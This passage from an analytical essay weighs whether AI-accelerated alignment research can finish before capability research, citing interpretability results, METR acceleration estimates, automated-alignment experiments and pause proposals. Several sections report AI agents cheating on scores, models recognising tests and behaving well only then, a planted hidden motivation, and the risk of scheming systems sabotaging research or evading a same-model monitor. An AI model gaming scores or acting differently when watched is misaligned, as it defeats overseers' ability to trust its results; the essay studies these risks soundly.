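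OpenAI's condition, like that of the 1976 fusion plans, was not met, so we can learn little from the outcome about whether four years would have been enough. The fusion planners stated their budgets in dollars, so anyone could check whether Congress had met them, but OpenAI's condition was vague enough that its two readings differ by a factor of four.

In September 2026, ten months before the deadline set in the 2023 plan, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, according to Fortune (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company now plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2023 plan needed a similar system as its starting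 point, but that date is eight months after the plan was supposed to end.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made two forecasts about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He gives the company's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also writes that he would bet strongly on interpretability, "on its current trajectory", producing a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

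The two dates are compatible because they refer to different goals. Detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is easier than diagnosing very advanced AI. The later forecast assumes that the field keeps its current trajectory, and Amodei worried that AI might advance too quickly to leave that much time.

### Explaining 307,200 neurons

Interpretability has already produced one large gain in speed. A language model such as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains many simple units called neurons. For each word or word fragment the model reads, every neuron produces a number called its activation. A neuron that is active only on "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on might represent days of the week.

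GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Examining each one for ten minutes would take a person about 26 years of full-time work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron, then scored each explanation.

1. GPT-4 read pieces of text marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
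2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of some text.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700. The project's apparent progress therefore depends heavily on what a planner counts.

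| Progress measure | Neurons | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Has an explanation | 307,200 | 100% |
| Has an explanation that scores at least 0.8 | 1,000 to 1,700 | 0.3% to 0.6% |

Coverage is the share of items for which researchers have some result. Understanding is the share for which that result also holds up under a new kind of test. GPT-4 brought coverage to 100%. However, the second row of the table is only an upper limit on understanding, because Huang and colleagues then tested a sample of 300 high-scoring explanations.

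Researchers wrote new sentences to test when each neuron was active. When an explanation implied that a neuron should be active, it was active 64% of the time. The explanations accounted for only half of the times the neurons were active. One neuron explained as "days of the week" did not respond to a mention of Thursday, but did respond to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

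An explanation with such errors could still score high because the score was based on only ten pieces of text, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random pieces mentions 2001. If 1% of all texts mention 2001, the chance of catching the mistake is about 5%.

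Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their explanations implied. Given the words "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from a sentence about a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons had this kind of effect. Engineers therefore could not rely on even the best explanations to change the model's behaviour.

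A linear forecast based on neurons explained per day would have correctly predicted when GPT-4 would finish the list. But repeating the process would not have helped with the 99% of neurons it had not explained well, because GPT-4 had already tried them.

### From neurons to features

Neurons turned out to be the wrong units to list, because no short explanation can be right for most of them. Amodei explains that most neurons respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, because this lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

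Researchers moved on to features, combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the model's activations in terms of a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes 16 million features in GPT-4. Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

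Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that is true of Claude 3 Sonnet, the 30 million features found in it are at most 3% of the total. Researchers had found a better unit, which made their list of work much longer. A planner who tracked coverage would have seen it fall from 100% to 3% or less and wrongly concluded that the field had gone backwards.

Explaining the items on the longer list is cheap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that explaining a million features with an openly available model costs $200. At that price, a billion would cost $200,000. But the researchers also found features that are hard to explain by the text that activates them. One made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs. They therefore added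 a test that changes a feature and checks whether the explanation fits what the model then writes.

Some researchers have stopped asking whether their work is on track to break a whole model down into understandable parts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes making this change. He now asks what a technique is useful for. Sparse autoencoders did well at suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

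### What interpretability can do in 2026

The natural language autoencoder, one of the newer tools, describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into text, and the second approximately reconstructs the activations from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

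Unlike the neuron explanations of 2023, these explanations have passed some tests of cause and effect. When asked to complete a rhyme, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to say "mouse", converted it back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme then changed about half the time. The tool also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the user's native language, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

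The explanations can still be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch an error like that by rereading the text, but they have no such check for a false claim about the model's reasoning. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each set of activations. The 2023 method covered every neuron but explained few of them well. Although this tool covers only a tiny part of what a model does, researchers have used it to find and fix a real fault.

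Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result directly relevant to Amodei's 2027 target. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor then tried to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the paper's new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

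That is at least a fourfold improvement, but it is still far from reliably detecting most problems. The test is hard because the auditor has to identify the single cause behind all the habits. In earlier experiments, auditors who could search the training data succeeded with interpretability tools. Anthropic has also used the new tool to audit real models before release. Still, "by 2027" leaves about a year on the most generous reading, and the published results make it unlikely that the company will meet the target as worded.

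*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that interpretability research is probably not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. If that is right, a forecast based on interpretability would give a date for a useful tool but not for a safe system.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants, according to Leike. If output rises in proportion to staff, they considered the assistants equivalent to speeding up research by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Experiments in 2026 gave AI agents much more independence.

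The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is the broadest of these. They first published it in August under a title that claimed automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes a narrower claim that fits the results better.

For each of the ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public tests. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method closed. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task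 is scored. The average over all ten failures was 59%.

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

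The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and they supplied about four per failure compared with the agents' 150 or so. Even if all the ideas came from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average lie 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. Still, trying 150 ideas is a real advantage when testing each one takes few resources. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search quickly where a score exists, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people.

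For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all the automated audits. But when the agents worked toward a single test instead of several, their methods did not generalize.

The study also includes a trial on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That attempt used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

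At that average speed, a linear estimate gives another 32 hours to a perfect score. The figure is absurd as a forecast for alignment because the score is a poor measure of it. The agent was working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so the audit was no longer an independent test. It also covered only ten known failures. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks, and they note that some failures may appear only when a model works for days.

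In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents trained a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The experiment cost about $18,000, and the agents' methods were less successful outside the original setting. A trial on a production model showed no clear gain. Wen and colleagues also applied two of the agents' ideas to other tasks. One worked for both mathematics and computer code, but the other worked only for mathematics.

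Both groups of agents sometimes cheated. In the earlier experiment, some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct answers from how the score changed. The researchers had not predicted this or the agents' other tricks. In the August study, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

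### Failures that nobody listed

Agents can only improve a score that someone has thought to create. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) examines a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper identifies the behaviours that led to the incident and reproduces them. Alignment tests did not look for most of these behaviours, and would probably have missed them anyway because building realistic tests takes so much skilled labour. The paper then presents an automated method that brought out the same behaviours from short descriptions, though it needed a lot of computing power. This method may speed up testing, but only for failures that someone has already thought to describe.

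Discovering new failures increases the scope of alignment work, and the same kind of scope growth delays large construction projects. A team that has fixed nine of ten known failures appears to be 90% finished. If a later incident reveals ten more, the team is 45% finished, even though none of its earlier work was wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the final step, combining test results into a safety assessment, is hard to check even when each result is correct. Suppose a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five about once in 3,000 tries. But if there is also a 5% chance that it recognises all five as tests and behaves well, it passes them all at least 5% of the time, about 160 times as often.

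Models sometimes recognise tests. In one set of tests for destructive actions during programming, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders found signs of this 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was under 1% in real conversations. Leike thinks this awareness has had only a minor effect on his company's audit scores so far.

Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about whether people can supervise automated alignment research. Leike expects researchers to be able to read and understand a human-level system's work because it is in their own field. Bowkis and colleagues reply that training an AI system to win human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. They also expect copies of one model to make similar mistakes, so agreement among many copies provides little reassurance.

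Both effects could already matter at the current scale. The agents in the August study produced far more methods than people could have checked by rerunning them, so an AI monitor reviewed their code. The monitor and the agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

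## The relative speed of alignment and capability research

AI agents that can search for better alignment methods can also search for ways to make AI more capable. Alignment research therefore needs to finish before capability research produces systems that nobody could safely run without the finished alignment methods.

Suppose alignment research needs A years at today's speed and capability research needs C years to reach the dangerous level. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by x and that of capability research by y, they take A/x and C/y years. Alignment finishes first only if

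x / y > A / C

If alignment research has 20 years of work left and capability research has 10, alignment research must speed up by more than twice as large a factor to finish first. These figures and the speed-ups in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows how much work either field has left.

| Effect of AI | Alignment finishes | Dangerous level arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 10 years |
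| Both go 5 times as fast | 4 years | 2 years |
| The same, but AI can't speed up a fifth of alignment work | 7.2 years | 2 years |
| Alignment goes 10 times as fast, capability twice as fast | 2 years | 5 years |

As in the first section's example, if alignment and capability research speed up equally, alignment still finishes second, but the gap shrinks, here from ten years to two. A much shorter delay to capability research would then close the gap.

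In the third row, 4 of alignment's 20 years go to work that AI can't accelerate, such as waiting for long experiments, and AI shortens the other 16 years to 3.2. By Amdahl's law, alignment takes at least 4 years however much AI accelerates the rest, so it would finish after capability research whenever capability research sped up by more than a factor of 2.5.

The last row reverses the order. A shortage of computing power limits capability research to a twofold gain, while alignment research gains tenfold because it needs less computing power.

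### Anthropic's pace

The most detailed evidence on capability research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

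The published estimate uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

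Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said these details could help other developers move faster. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

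Forecasters had mostly expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. In an older pilot forecast by METR (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that, before 2029, a year's worth of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take only four months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. That would be a threefold speed-up, so a doubling at one company falls short of it.

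### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
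2. Researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast then require four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the factor has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about ten.

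Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up by a factor of about 12, which is surprisingly close to the calculated result. But that result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give a factor of about 3 instead of 9.

Staff could also overestimate their own speed if they judge it by how quickly they now write code. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, describes a limit like Amdahl's law: if half of researchers' time goes to other necessary work, instant coding can at most double their output.

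AI assistance that provides ten times the labour but only doubles the pace of capability research might speed up alignment research by much more than a factor of two, if alignment research depends less on computing power.

### Reasons to expect a slower course

OpenAI's data seem to show an even sharper acceleration than Anthropic's. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures the errors in the model's predictions, so lower is better.

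In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss for 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. On these lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

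In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a simpler explanation than AI doing the research: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. If the same total fall were spread evenly over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, it would be about 0.05 a year, or twice the earlier rate. The sevenfold figure therefore depends partly on when OpenAI released improvements it had been developing for longer.

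Loss can also hide progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A planner who watched only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years and might now overestimate how much that progress has sped up.

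A total's growth rate can rise even when the growth rates of its parts don't. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

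*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on AI as a researcher. It tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model proposed experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. The same agent ran experiments for 24 human experts. The models and experts each had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. The best models' computing efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025.

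The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The first trend gives a 16-fold gain per year, and the second about 1.8-fold. So AI is rapidly getting better at matching an expert's result cheaply, but only gradually better at surpassing it. If dangerous capabilities require much better results than experts now produce, the slower trend is probably the better guide.

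Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with a component that was not in the literature. They found none in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments. The experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive.

The effect of faster research on capabilities also depends on what produced past gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers need computing power to find out which algorithms work. A shortage of computing power would therefore slow capability research even if AI supplied unlimited ideas.

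### The optimistic argument

The hope that AI will help alignment research finish in time rests on five premises.

1. AI will greatly multiply the speed of research.
2. Alignment research will gain at least as much as capability research.
3. The gain will come before AI reaches the dangerous level.
4. No slow step will remain in alignment research.
5. People will be able to trust the results.

Even if all five are true, the conclusion doesn't follow when alignment starts behind. If alignment has 20 years of work left and capability research has 10, gaining "at least as much" can still leave alignment finishing later. The argument needs either a larger gain for alignment or a reason to think alignment has less work left.

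All five premises also have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one third. The chance of finishing in time could be higher, because a deliberate slowdown of capability research could make up for a premise that fails.

The first premise has the strongest evidence. This includes METR's estimate, TasteVal, and Anthropic's report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The main objection is that most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it has measured may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment in choosing goals.

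*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports that concern. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers human researchers published in the same areas. The agents often found the directions people were pursuing but did much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. However, the agents' scores depend partly on agreement with human researchers, so an agent with better ideas could also score badly.

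### Which field gains more

The shortage of computing power is the best support for the second premise. If Cotra is right, AI has multiplied the labour of capability researchers by about ten but only doubled the speed of their progress. Much alignment work uses small models and short training runs, so a tenfold increase in labour might speed it up more.

The more computing power alignment research needs, the less it gains from extra labour. If alignment progress also rose with the square root of labour, ten times the labour would make it only 3.2 times as fast. In the illustrative case, alignment would then take 6.3 years, while capability research at twice its current speed would take 5. Alignment research would have to become at least four times as fast to finish first. For ten times the labour to achieve that, labour would need an exponent of about 0.6 and computing power one of 0.4.

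The main objection is that capability research has clearer feedback, so it may well reach a tenfold speed-up first. A researcher who changes a training method can measure its effect on loss or on a programming test, while alignment researchers often have no such score. Developers can also use a clear score to train better agents. Pretraining research could be an exception because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power.

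TasteVal gives a rough idea of how much feedback matters. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scores, so the comparison was also unfair to the model.

Models do poorly at judging research proposals, an alignment task without a clear score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5, then used the scores to form 92 pairs in which people mostly agreed on the better proposal. Claude Fable 5 picked that proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's improvement over chance was only about a third of the human's.

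Some alignment work can be scored, as Anthropic's agents showed by beating human ideas for fixing known failures. Some also benefits from many mediocre attempts. Researchers building a monitor to catch misbehaving AI systems need many examples of attacks, and even attacks that would fool only an amateur can be useful.

Capability research may also lose some of its advantage. Once models can handle most week-long tasks, researchers have to test them on longer ones, and each test takes longer too. They can substitute quicker tests, but those may not measure the same skills.

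### Judging automated alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of research are easier to automate than others because their results are easier to judge. The easiest to judge are "number-go-up" tasks, in which success means a higher score. Next is normal science, in which researchers test ideas by experiment. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can do little to judge it except think about the argument.

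Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging such work. He expects more trouble with conceptual questions, such as how a system much more capable than its makers might behave. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop and test better ways of judging the conceptual work.

This plan is reasonable, but it adds a serial step, since the conceptual work can't safely begin until the experimental work is done.

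Another reason for hope, according to Carlsmith, is that companies will want to automate many kinds of hard-to-judge work, including parts of capability research, so they will pay for better ways to check it. Alignment researchers can use the same methods. But he notes that AI could speed up capability research well before companies have solved these problems for science in general. Mistakes in alignment research would also do more harm than mistakes in most other fields.

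Reviewers have to judge the researcher as well as the result. When they read a colleague's paper, they usually have good evidence that the author was trying to get it right. They often lack such evidence about an AI system, which might have learned to write what reviewers like. A scheming system might sabotage the work. So the fifth premise can fail even when the AI is as good at alignment research as the best people.

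Human agreement is an imperfect standard too. Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement by letting researchers discuss their disagreements and keeping only high-confidence judgments. Agreement on ordinary proposals is presumably lower, and researchers who agree can still be wrong.

### Whether the gain comes in time

A large speed-up in alignment research helps much less if it comes late. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of work at its current speed, while capability research runs at five times its current speed from today and reaches the dangerous level in two years. A 20-fold speed-up of alignment research starting today would finish the work in one year. If the speed-up started after 18 months, 18.5 years of work would remain, and researchers would complete only 10 years of it in the last six months. They would need a 37-fold speed-up to finish in time.

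Carlsmith gives the best reason to expect AI help with alignment research in time. He thinks an AI system able to take control from people would also be able to do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, so somebody would probably have systems that could do this research for at least some time before having ones that could take control. But people would still have to get this work out of the systems safely, and they might have only months to do it. Even then, Carlsmith considers a lack of time, staff or computing power a serious risk to the plan.

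A company with a lead over its rivals could gain some of the time needed for alignment research. In the simplest lead-time model, a cautious developer is six months ahead and advances as fast as its rivals until its AI models are close to the dangerous level. It then stops capability research and uses all its computers for alignment research until the rivals catch up.

For illustration, suppose those computers can generate 20 million tokens per second. Each AI researcher follows ten lines of thought at once, at 50 tokens per second each, so it uses 500 tokens per second and the company can run 40,000 of them. Suppose also that an AI researcher needs 100 tokens to do what a person does in one second. It then thinks five times as fast as a person and works three times as many hours, which makes it 15 times as fast overall.

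In six months each AI researcher does 7.5 years of work, and together they do 300,000 person-years. The work in Soares's toy model totals only 1,000 person-years, so linear extrapolation gives about 15 hours. But the model's 5-year chunks of parallel work would take four months, and its 25-year chains would take 20 months. A six-month lead is therefore long enough to finish the chunks but much too short for the chains.

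The model also assumes that nobody steals the company's AI system; a theft would end the company's lead at once. And the company would have to stop its most valuable work just as investors and customers expected a better product. Committing in advance to stop would be safer.

The fourth premise, that no slow step will remain, could be false because people have to check the results. If each of the 40,000 AI researchers did 15 months of work in a calendar month and wrote one paper per month of work, together they would produce 600,000 papers in that calendar month. A thousand experts who each reviewed one paper every working day could review about 20,000 of them, or one in 30.

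Carlsmith answers that people needn't approve every step. They can review the work while it continues and intervene when they find a problem. This saves time when most of the work is sound. But if reviewers find a serious mistake three months late, AI researchers working at 15 times human speed may have built almost four years' worth of human work on top of it.

### Slowing capability research on purpose

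Deliberately slowing capability research can change which field finishes first, even if AI speeds up alignment research no more than capability research. If both go five times as fast, capability research finishes two years before alignment research, so a two-year pause in capability research would produce a tie. At today's speeds, the pause would have to last ten years. The shorter pause is enough only if alignment researchers can keep using their AI tools during it. If AI can speed up only four-fifths of alignment work, the pause has to last 5.2 years.

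In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. METR was then midway through the study that found his own company, Anthropic, moving twice as fast (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The study ended about six weeks after the essay, too early to tell whether his call had any effect.

Pachocki has proposed a more specific slowdown. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and none would cross a limit until it met a stated milestone for understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a fixed-length pause, this would make the date of the next capability level depend on progress in safety. If companies kept to the limits and the milestones measured the right things, capability research could not get ahead of safety research.

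Both conditions are hard to meet. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A company could stay below a loss limit and still make its models much more capable, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Companies also have to notice when they reach a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

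Companies could also use a pause to find better training methods for when it ended. Suppose a two-year pause stopped large training runs but let half of capability research continue. In the fivefold case, the dangerous level would then arrive after three years instead of four, a year before alignment research finished. This partial pause would have to last four years for the two to happen at the same time.
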